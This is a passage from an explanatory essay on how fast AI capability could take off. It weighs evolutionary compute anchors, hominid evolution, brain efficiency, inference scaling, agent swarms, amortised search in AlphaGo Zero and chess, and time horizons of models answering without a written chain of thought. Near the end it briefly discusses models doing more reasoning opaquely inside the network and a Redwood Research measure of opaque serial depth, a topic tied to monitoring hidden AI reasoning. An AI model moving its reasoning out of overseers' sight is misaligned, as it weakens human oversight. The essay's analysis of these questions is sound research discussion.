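The unadjusted figures differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the compute required depends heavily on whether AI must repeat evolution or only a childhood. The raw childhood figure was too low for the methods of the time. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, more than a childhood on this estimate, and was far from matching an adult. The evolution figure of 10^41 FLOP is much too high as a requirement for advanced AI, since AI built with far less compute is already proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for years. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) judges a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, although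 it credits Cotra's report with foreseeing much of the AI boom.

Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains came from evolution and whose knowledge came from thousands of years of trial and error. AI can reuse the results of that search instead of repeating it, which is part of why it needs less trial and error than evolution did. But this doesn't show that the original search was avoidable.

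Evolution also passes on surprisingly little information. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, or six billion bits. The brain has around 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), so the genome holds at most one bit per 170,000 synapses. That leaves room for rules about how the brain grows and learns, but for hardly any of the detailed knowledge an adult has. Much of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence, and genome size is no measure of it, since the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

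By Cotra's estimate, evolution used more than 10^31 FLOP of neural computation for each bit in the human genome. That would be extremely wasteful if the purpose was to design a brain, but most of that computation only kept worms alive. The genome's small size doesn't prove that a brain's design is easy to find, because even a short answer can be hard to find, as with a four-digit lock code or the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which fits on three lines. But it does suggest searching for short programs that can learn, rather than for finished brains. Some developers do something similar with evolutionary program search, which varies computer code and keeps the versions that score best.

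### What the hominid record can show

The fact that blind evolution produced intelligence on Earth doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how hard it is will live on a planet where it did. In that case, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution's computation would leave out all the failed searches on other planets.

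Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains their main conclusion with an example about locks. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Nearly everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks took no longer on average than the ten-hour ones. Similarly, the timing of very improbable steps in evolution is little evidence of how improbable they were. On planets where intelligence evolved, such steps should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history.

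The origin of life or of multicellular organisms could therefore have been almost impossibly unlikely. Yudkowsky argues that the path from early hominids to modern humans was too short to contain such an unlikely step, so it was probably about as easy as it looks. This path also matters most for takeoff, because it led from ape-like ability to human ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses hominid evolution to argue that improving intelligence doesn't take exponentially more effort at each step. Going from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and going from there to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. If gains had been getting rapidly harder, the later step should have taken much longer. The gains also didn't take a hundred times more hardware, since human brains are only about four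 times the size of a chimpanzee's.

A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking is of little use, natural selection should favour a smaller brain. Because hominid brains grew instead, Yudkowsky concludes that better brain algorithms made additional neurons more valuable, so improvements in software and hardware reinforced each other.

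Perhaps selection for intelligence was much stronger in the later steps. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened to some extent, but thinks genetics limits how much of the record it can explain. A mutation that gives its carriers a fractional advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the wait is 875 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought only a tiny benefit, most of them would have disappeared. Small gains in intelligence could still have spread if mates strongly preferred slightly cleverer partners, because those gains would then have brought large reproductive benefits.

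Yudkowsky also expects engineers to have an easier time than evolution did. If a part is useful only in combination with another, natural selection can't favour it until the other part is common, whereas an engineer can plan both together. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times because the intermediate stages are rarely useful. Human engineers could build wheels without needing each intermediate stage to be useful.

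This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence always requires exponentially more search, but weaker evidence for a runaway. Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing linear returns to evolution's cumulative effort, or slightly better. In the earlier derivation, linear returns correspond to p = 1, which gives steady exponential growth, the boundary of a runaway. Skull size is also a poor measure of how fast someone can do research. Yudkowsky also considers whether much of humanity's advantage came from language, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. That could be a one-time gain, and AI trained on human text already has much of it.

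### A simple core of intelligence?

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, makes a bolder argument based on the brain. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered. In his view, language models make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has roughly 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to fit in the small human genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Evolution can't have stored these solutions in advance, so people must have found them with a general ability to learn.

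If AI developers discovered this algorithm, Byrnes thinks they could train human-level AI from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, using a thousand times less compute than language models took in 2022. With PaLM as the 2022 baseline, that would be about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which one high-end card could perform in about a year. This is hundreds of times less than Cotra's raw estimate for a childhood. Byrnes also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, whereas AI 2027's scenario involves millions. He thinks takeoff would last two years at most, even if the AI did not improve itself, because human researchers would already have removed most of the waste.

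Byrnes argues that the algorithm can be simple and valuable even though nobody has found it, because simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. Inventors took decades to put wheels on suitcases, and researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics until Judea Pearl and others offered a clear framework.

Critics doubt the change would be so sudden. They expect developers to find an inefficient version first and run it on huge clusters of chips, long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Language models also have a fairly simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but making them work as well as they do still took years of research. Since natural selection builds complex organs through small changes that are each useful, a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. This last argument is not decisive, because someone copying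 a finished steam engine one part at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but very little more to go far beyond it. Critics estimate from the training of AlphaGo Zero that each tenfold increase in compute improved its play by only about two to four standard deviations of skill among human Go players. At that rate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute. An AI company with large data centres could supply that quickly, but the increase isn't negligible.

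The critics' argument that early, inefficient versions will come first seems stronger the more developers can combine new ideas with existing systems. Byrnes thinks the missing algorithm would be hard to combine with language models, and that these models will never carry out ambitious projects without human help. But AI has made major mathematical discoveries since Byrnes wrote, so whatever today's systems lack doesn't prevent them from doing original work.

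### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that AI could not quickly become vastly more efficient than the brain, because brains are already close to Pareto-efficient, meaning that improving one quality, such as speed, would require sacrificing another, such as low energy use. If so, more intelligence would take more computation in fairly predictable amounts. Today's AI could still get much better by catching up with the brain's learning methods, but after that it would need more or better hardware.

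A high-end gaming card like Byrnes's can do about 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly his upper estimate of what a brain needs, but only when it multiplies large grids of mostly nonzero numbers. Most of a brain's neurons are silent at any given moment, and a graphics card is much less efficient at simulating such sparse activity.

Those who see more room for improvement point out that brains are recent products of evolution and spend a lot of energy pumping ions in and out of cells to send signals. They add that if chimpanzee brains are also near the limit of efficiency, that limit didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable with brains only four times as large. If chimpanzee brains aren't near the limit, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have reached it just as humans appeared.

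A brain made of efficient neurons can still use an inefficient method. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations per second. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, Kasparov's had several hundred thousand times more computing power than the program used. Evolution didn't select brains for chess or AI research, so AI may be able to do research with much less computation than brains use, even if neurons are hard to beat. But chess has exact rules and is easy to simulate, so the room for improvement in research could be much smaller.

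An intermediate estimate is that better software could improve AI 10- to 1,000-fold before further progress requires new hardware. A hundredfold improvement might take 6 to 12 months, which is very fast, but far slower than scenarios in which AI improves more than 10,000-fold within days.

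## How far does thinking longer at run time go, and does its cost last?

Developers can often get better answers from a model by giving it more inference compute, even without improving the underlying algorithm. If better training can replace that extra computation, the compute needed per answer should fall as models improve. Otherwise, models will need the extra computation every time they answer a hard problem.

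### One long attempt or many short ones

A model can use extra tokens in one long attempt or in many parallel ones. In a long attempt, it can build on partial results, correct mistakes and switch approaches. With parallel attempts, a program runs the model many times on the same problem and picks one of the answers. The attempts don't build on each other, and all the computation that produced the rejected answers is search waste.

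Parallel attempts are useful only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Over 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but an answer picked at random from those attempts still has only a 1% chance of being correct. Choosing the most common answer works only if the correct one turns up more often than any particular wrong one.

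An unreliable check also limits the gain from more attempts. If 1% of attempts are correct, and a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has only a 17% chance of being correct. More attempts can't raise that figure. To raise it to 90%, the check would have to accept no more than about one wrong answer in 900. The rarer correct answers are, the more reliable the check has to be. Some fields have very good checks. Lean can verify a formal proof, and programmers can test code, although tests miss some bugs.

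In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and up to 999 submitted answers. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each submission was correct. Repeated submission improved scores on every benchmark. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks.

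Parallel attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks. They worked worst on tasks where the model works step by step on a computer, probably because each new attempt has to repeat the early steps. The scores with feedback show what a model can do with a perfect check. New research problems often have no such check, so extra tokens may help less with them.

### Where the gains level off

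Most of the McFadyen team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. On AISI's hacking tasks, success rates kept rising with the token budget, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only with ten million tokens or more. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes.

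Even where scores keep rising, each improvement takes more computation than the last. Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that scores typically rise in a straight line when token use grows exponentially. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens therefore raises scores only about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared many models on several benchmarks and found that scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens, whichever half-year the models came from. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually use more of them before levelling off. AISI saw a similar change on hacking tasks. Older models soon lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly raised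 the cost. Since November 2025, the best models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

Some of the plateaus may be artificial. Ruiloba Portilla compared separate runs by different models, and a model may write a lot because it is struggling. McFadyen and colleagues note that time limits and step caps can make a score level off before the model reaches its real limit. But if the measured plateaus are even roughly accurate, an AI that could improve only by thinking longer would soon get stuck. Better training seems to have raised the limit each time.

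### Trading training for thinking time

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that developers could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude and keep similar performance by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla found a similar rate for more recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while the best trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

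Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. By a common rule of thumb, a model trained with a tenth of the compute should have about a third as many adjustable numbers, and so need about a third of the compute per token. It would then match the larger model with about 4.5 times the inference compute instead of 14 times.

At either rate, a popular model is worth the extra training. Training with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24 takes an extra 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the smaller model needs 14 times the inference compute, the larger one makes up for its extra training once running it has used about 7% as much compute as training it did. If the factor is 4.5, that happens at about 25%. Ord notes that major AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve customers than to train models. This supports the idea that developers can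 use compute once, in training, to avoid using it every time the model runs, although much of training is not search.

Longer thinking and extra training can substitute for each other only within limits. Once a smaller model's score levels off, extra tokens can't help it catch up, and extra training brings diminishing gains if the model can't think for longer. Ruiloba Portilla's best-matched comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times more compute to train, and both can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget.

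How much each model gained from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the easier problems were already within the smaller model's reach. If the pattern is general, longer thinking is a poor substitute for more training when problems are hardest, which is when an AI trying to improve itself would most need that substitute. However, each curve has only three points, too few to measure its slope precisely. The GPQA comparison is also limited, because models trained with more compute may differ in age, design and training data as well.

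Developers often make the opposite trade, using more text to train a model that is smaller than recommended by the Chinchilla rule, a formula for the model size that makes the best use of a given training budget. Training then takes more computation for the same ability, but each later use takes less. On Ruiloba Portilla's trend line, the size of new models relative to the Chinchilla recommendation falls by about 42% a year. This decline can't continue indefinitely. Huang and colleagues found that models below a certain size never learn rare, complex tasks, however much data they get, because common tasks take up all their capacity.

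### Does every use carry the cost?

Ord thinks much of AI's recent progress carries a lasting cost because it depends on longer reasoning. To measure how much, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably built from. Reinforcement learning had made the model somewhat better at a given length of reasoning and had also taught it to use chains of thought up to 30 times longer. Ord estimated how much each change added to the scores on three benchmarks.

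| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for a longer chain of thought with every answer. If each answer takes 30 times more tokens, that multiple doesn't shrink when the company serves a billion answers. The table covers only one model, and it doesn't show that the older model could have made most of these gains just by writing more. The longer chains became useful only with reinforcement learning.

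In October 2025, Ord estimated that 100 times more inference compute raises performance as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI explains that this estimate comes mainly from two graphs OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added roughly half as much, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases instead of two. If Ord is right, developers can't easily replace long chains of thought with more reinforcement learning, and adding more mostly makes the chains even longer.

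Epoch AI agrees that new, harder tasks often need more steps, and that users pay for those steps each time. But it doubts that the cost lasts, because newer models reach the same performance with far less computation. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that in December 2025. But each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total price fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI thinks the general trend is faster than that.

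Epoch AI also questions the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord judged the slopes from only a few points. Methods may also have improved since then. In one study at much smaller scales, a newer reinforcement learning method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, since it was a small part of the cost of training.

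The FrontierMath result is strong evidence against the strict form of irreducible search. If every hard problem needed a fixed amount of search whatever the algorithm, a newer model could not have reached the same score with about a ninth of the tokens. Some of this reduction in tokens may be specific to benchmarks, where distilled models do unusually well, and models below a certain size probably can't be good general-purpose agents. The result also concerns a level of performance an earlier model had already reached. An AI doing research would mostly work on problems at the limit of its ability, where Ord's point about cost is strongest.

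In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, Ord predicts that this will slow progress appreciably only from 2027 onwards, and that benchmarks that ignore cost may not show the problem much. Ord also thinks benchmarks now overstate ability in general, because developers concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks that are easy to check.

### Harder thinking or larger tasks?

Agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) now use much more computation per task than they used to, partly because they do longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests agents, has found that the length of the software tasks agents can complete, measured by how long a person would take, grew exponentially over seven years. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks whether the cost has grown too.

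In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research proposes comparing an AI's cost with what a person would cost for the same task, rather than measuring total cost, because a person also needs ten times longer for a task that is ten times as large. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and $1,000 for a ten-hour task. An AI that does them for $5 and $50 spends more on the second because it is larger, but each costs 5% of the human price. If the AI instead needs $50 for the one-hour task, it is thinking harder about the same work, and its spending can only about double before a person is cheaper.

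Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. It thinks the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was an exception, because it probably depended partly on using much more inference compute relative to the cost of a person. The graphs in its post use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they don't measure how large each effect was.

For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI researchers measured the fewest tokens that any tested model used in a successful run. This number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The fit is loose, and AISI's rounded figures rise faster than that, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. Sampling could also affect the result, since tasks that no model solved have no successful run to measure.

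Even the most efficient run needs more computation for a longer task, but this may be weak evidence for irreducible search, because much of that computation may not be search. Redwood Research notes that an agent has to write out a large program in full, even if it gets every line right first time, whereas it could in principle give a numerical answer to a mathematics problem in a single token. AISI's measurements don't separate useful steps from abandoned ones, so we can't use them to work out how much of the computation is wasted on search.

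Another AISI result suggests that models gain less from extra tokens than people do from extra time. When AISI raised the token limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to about 14. Task length rose only sevenfold for a 20-fold increase in the limit, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. Most of the 20-fold increase went into larger tasks, in Redwood Research's sense, and the rest into more effort per unit of work.

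For tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research thinks extra inference compute can be worthwhile even with much worse returns. It gives the example that doubling a task's length might take eight times as much inference compute. At that rate, a task 16 times longer would take 4,096 times as much compute, or 256 times as much per hour of human work. A model could use this extra compute to get some way past its normal limit, but it would soon cost more than a person.

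### What can a swarm of agents add?

A long attempt takes time as well as compute, because the model writes its tokens one after another. Developers can reduce the wait with a swarm, a group of agents that work in parallel and exchange messages. Unlike agents making independent parallel attempts, those in a swarm can divide up a task and share what they find.

In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) describes Ord's comparison of agent swarms with single agents. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent, but each member needed only half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. In general, using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes" and also see it in human research teams.

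The losses build up as a swarm grows. At Ord's rates, a thousand agents achieve as much as one agent using 27 to 125 times the tokens. If those rates held at that size, the swarm could finish a task that many times sooner, but would use 8 to 37 times as much computation in total. Swarms are therefore useful to people who need results quickly and have plenty of chips. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms will make AI dramatically more capable. Clark is more optimistic and expects the returns to improve as developers learn to coordinate agents.

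Swarms may compare better with single agents on very long tasks. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that, it has to replace earlier work with a summary (compaction), which may lose important details. Ord guesses that a single agent gains less from extra tokens after this point, which could make a swarm competitive, although a swarm's members also have to rely on summaries of each other's work. Compaction doesn't stop progress. McFadyen and colleagues used it whenever the text in view passed 130,000 tokens, and scores on several benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets.

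These rates matter for takeoff because an AI company could use a more efficient algorithm to run more copies of its AI researchers. In the earlier model of takeoff, an AI at level I supplies research effort at rate I, and progress runs away if the difficulty exponent p is below 1. If every gain went into running more copies, and the copies got in each other's way as much as Ord's agents do, effort would grow only as I^λ, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Progress would then run away only if p were below λ. This penalty doesn't apply to gains that make each agent faster or cleverer. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but found that the agents work together about as well as people do.

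## Can a model learn to do without its own search?

Newer models often need far fewer tokens than older ones to reach the same score, so training can replace some of the thinking a model would otherwise do at run time. If training could replace nearly all of that thinking, developers could pay for a search once and then run millions of copies that skip it. Experiments on board games and language models give some idea of how much training can replace.

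### Working out an answer or learning it

Direct optimisation means working out the best answer to each problem when it arrives. Given a problem x, the program compares possible answers a and returns the one with the highest score:

answer(x) = the a that maximises score(x, a)

An amortised system instead learns a function f that goes straight from problems to answers. The function contains adjustable numbers, written θ, and training sets them using problems that someone has already solved:

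θ = the setting that minimises the average error of f(x; θ) over the solved examples

Training can replace direct optimisation, which searches for an answer to each problem separately, with a single search for the settings of a function that handles them all. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains that this works when the same kind of problem recurs, because the function can use what the problems have in common. The function can then be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch.

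A chess program that searches needs only the rules and plays better the longer it runs, whereas a network trained on solved positions needs millions of them, and running it longer doesn't improve its answer. Unlimited training would only make the network reproduce its examples more accurately, including their mistakes.

People seem to do some of both. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, point out that a method with no memory needs as much computation to answer the same question twice as to answer two different questions. Human vision works differently, since most people struggle to see the dalmatian in a well-known blotchy photograph at first, but recognise it instantly every time once they have found it.

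To test whether people reuse earlier answers when they reason, Gershman and Goodman told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if their superior had defected, and 0.3 otherwise. Participants then judged from partial information whether particular officers had defected. One harder question contained an easier one as a step. The answers to these two questions were correlated among people who saw the easier one first (0.28), but not among people who saw it later. In a second experiment, seeing the easier question first also made people faster at the harder one. The correlation is weak and the puzzle was very simple, so it remains unclear how widely people can reuse a stored answer.

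### When does learning pay?

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes amortisation as doing computation upfront so that later answers come quickly. By the break-even rule introduced earlier, training that costs D pays for itself after D/(s − c) problems, where s is the cost of a search and c is the cost of a learned answer. If D = $1 million, s = $100 and c = $1, a company breaks even after about 10,100 problems. After a million problems, it has spent $2 million instead of $100 million.

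Much of D may be spent on the solved examples. At $100 each, $1 million buys 10,000 of them, close to the break-even number. In general, if searches make up most of the training cost, the network has to answer about as many new problems as it trained on before it saves money.

The rule also assumes that learned answers are as good as searched ones. Suppose the network solves only a share h of the problems, and the company still has to search for the rest. The break-even point becomes D/(hs − c), which is about 20,400 problems if the network solves half of them and a million if it solves 2%. If it solves 1% or less, training never breaks even. These figures assume that the company can spot the network's failures at no cost, and any such cost would raise the break-even point.

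### How AlphaGo Zero absorbed its own search

In the simplest kind of amortisation, a network copies a fixed teacher and can't get much better than that teacher. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit because its teacher was its own search, which improved whenever the network did. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop:

1. A neural network takes in a Go position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its settings start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.
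2. The program searches from that position by running 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, which the network then evaluates. The simulations favour moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.
3. The program picks a move, usually one that many simulations passed through. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
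4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's preferences, and its estimates get closer to the actual results.
5. The program plays more games with the improved network, which guides the next searches better.

Suppose the network gives some move a probability of 10%, but the lines that begin with it turn out well, and 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 75%. When a similar position comes up, the network gives the move a higher probability from the start, so the search can look further ahead instead of rediscovering it.

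Training minimises (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of that result, π is the share of simulations that went through each move, and p is the probability the network gives that move.

In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. If a game lasts about 200 moves, those games took around 1.6 trillion simulations. After 36 hours the program was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games.

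Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The larger version reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, the same network reached 3,055 by playing the move to which it gave the highest probability.

The network had learned much of what search finds. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144, only 89 points above the network alone, and it needed search and 176 graphics cards to reach that rating. But the network alone was still 2,130 points below the full program and, by the Elo formula, would win about one in 200,000 games against it. Search stayed valuable because a network that plays better without search also guides search better, so training raised both ratings.

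Ord (2025) discusses this loop in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* under its general name, iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification improves a model's answers by giving it more computation at run time. Distillation then trains the next version to give those better answers directly. Ord estimates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds before it stopped improving.

Something similar might work for language models. A developer would let a model reason at length, train it to give equally good answers immediately, let the new version reason at length, and so on. Ord thinks this could greatly speed up AI progress and would arguably count as recursive self-improvement. But as of October 2025, he had seen no AI company do it successfully with language models. The gains might level off after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model or take too long. Go's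 rules also settle who won every game, an advantage most fields lack. Ord thinks the loop might work in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere.

### Chess at a glance

Google DeepMind later tested how well a network could copy a chess engine's search in a single round. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran the engine Stockfish for a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion scored moves, which one copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the scores.

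The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

Against other programs on Lichess, it was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. Programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, people tend to resign lost positions that programs play out, and ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable. The researchers also held a tournament in which programs played with and without search.

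| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| The new network, compared with the Stockfish setting it imitates | 2,299 | 2,711 |

The gap is between 410 and 480 points in each row, so the player without search would score roughly 6% to 9% against the player with it. The gap in Go is much wider, perhaps partly because AlphaZero and Leela ran only 400 simulations per move in this tournament, while AlphaGo Zero had time for many thousands.

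Doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 rating points, and Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether further growth would ever close the remaining gap of 412. The best engines, Stockfish and Leela, still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists them at 3,652 and 3,444 in April 2026, on a different rating scale.

The network saw only the current position, so it couldn't tell when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. In completely winning positions, many moves got nearly the same top score, so it sometimes switched between winning plans and never finished the game. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the grandmaster rating includes a little search.

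Even without that help, the network still searched one move deep, in the sense of search used here, because it scored every legal move (about 30 in a typical position) and played the best one. Ruoss and colleagues also say it is impractically slow and would do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. In the break-even rule, that suggests c could be larger than s, in which case no number of games would make up for the computation used in training. A network can therefore remove nearly all the search from a task without reducing the computation the task takes.

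### How much thinking fits into an immediate answer?

The closest test for a language model is to make it answer without a chain of thought. *Think Fast*, which Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Its 43 benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools. For each model, the researchers estimated a time horizon, which is how long people typically need for the questions that the model answers correctly half the time.

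GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The researchers also measured difficulty independently of human speed, by counting the tokens an older reasoning model, o3-mini, used in its shortest successful attempt at each question. GPT-5.5 could immediately answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Newer networks can evidently do in one go some of the reasoning that older ones had to write out.

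The horizon without written reasoning doubled about every 373 days, though the true figure could plausibly be between 167 and 691. METR's horizon for software tasks, where models can write out their reasoning, doubled every 182 days. At those rates, horizons with written reasoning roughly quadruple each year, while horizons without it double. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The two trends cover different tasks, so the horizons themselves aren't comparable, but for several years models got better at using extra thinking much faster than they learned to do without it.

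OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then broke the slower trend in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. At the earlier rate, going from three minutes to that range would have taken about two and a half to four years, but GPT-5.5 and Astra came out in the same year. The estimate is rough because Astra answered nearly all the questions correctly. *Think Fast* also relied on another AI model to guess how long people would need for many of its questions, and some of the questions test memory more than reasoning.

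Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly why Astra improved so much. It reportedly has "recurrent depth", meaning that it runs text through some of its layers more than once before producing each token (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*). Subramani (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*) suspects that this looping helps because the network gets several chances to look up facts and can pass far more information between loops than a single written token could carry. Raschka (*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*) doubts that looping explains why Astra writes less. He thinks a stronger model needs less scratch text because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

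These explanations imply different savings in computation. If Astra makes fewer false starts, training has removed some wasted search. If it loops, some of the work may only have moved from the written text into the network, where it still takes computation. But the amount that could have moved this way is probably small. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between pieces of readable text. According to Subramani, Astra's chain is apparently no more than twice as long as GPT-4's. Writing 1,500 tokens, by contrast, means running the whole network about 1,500 times in a row.

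### Where learned answers run out

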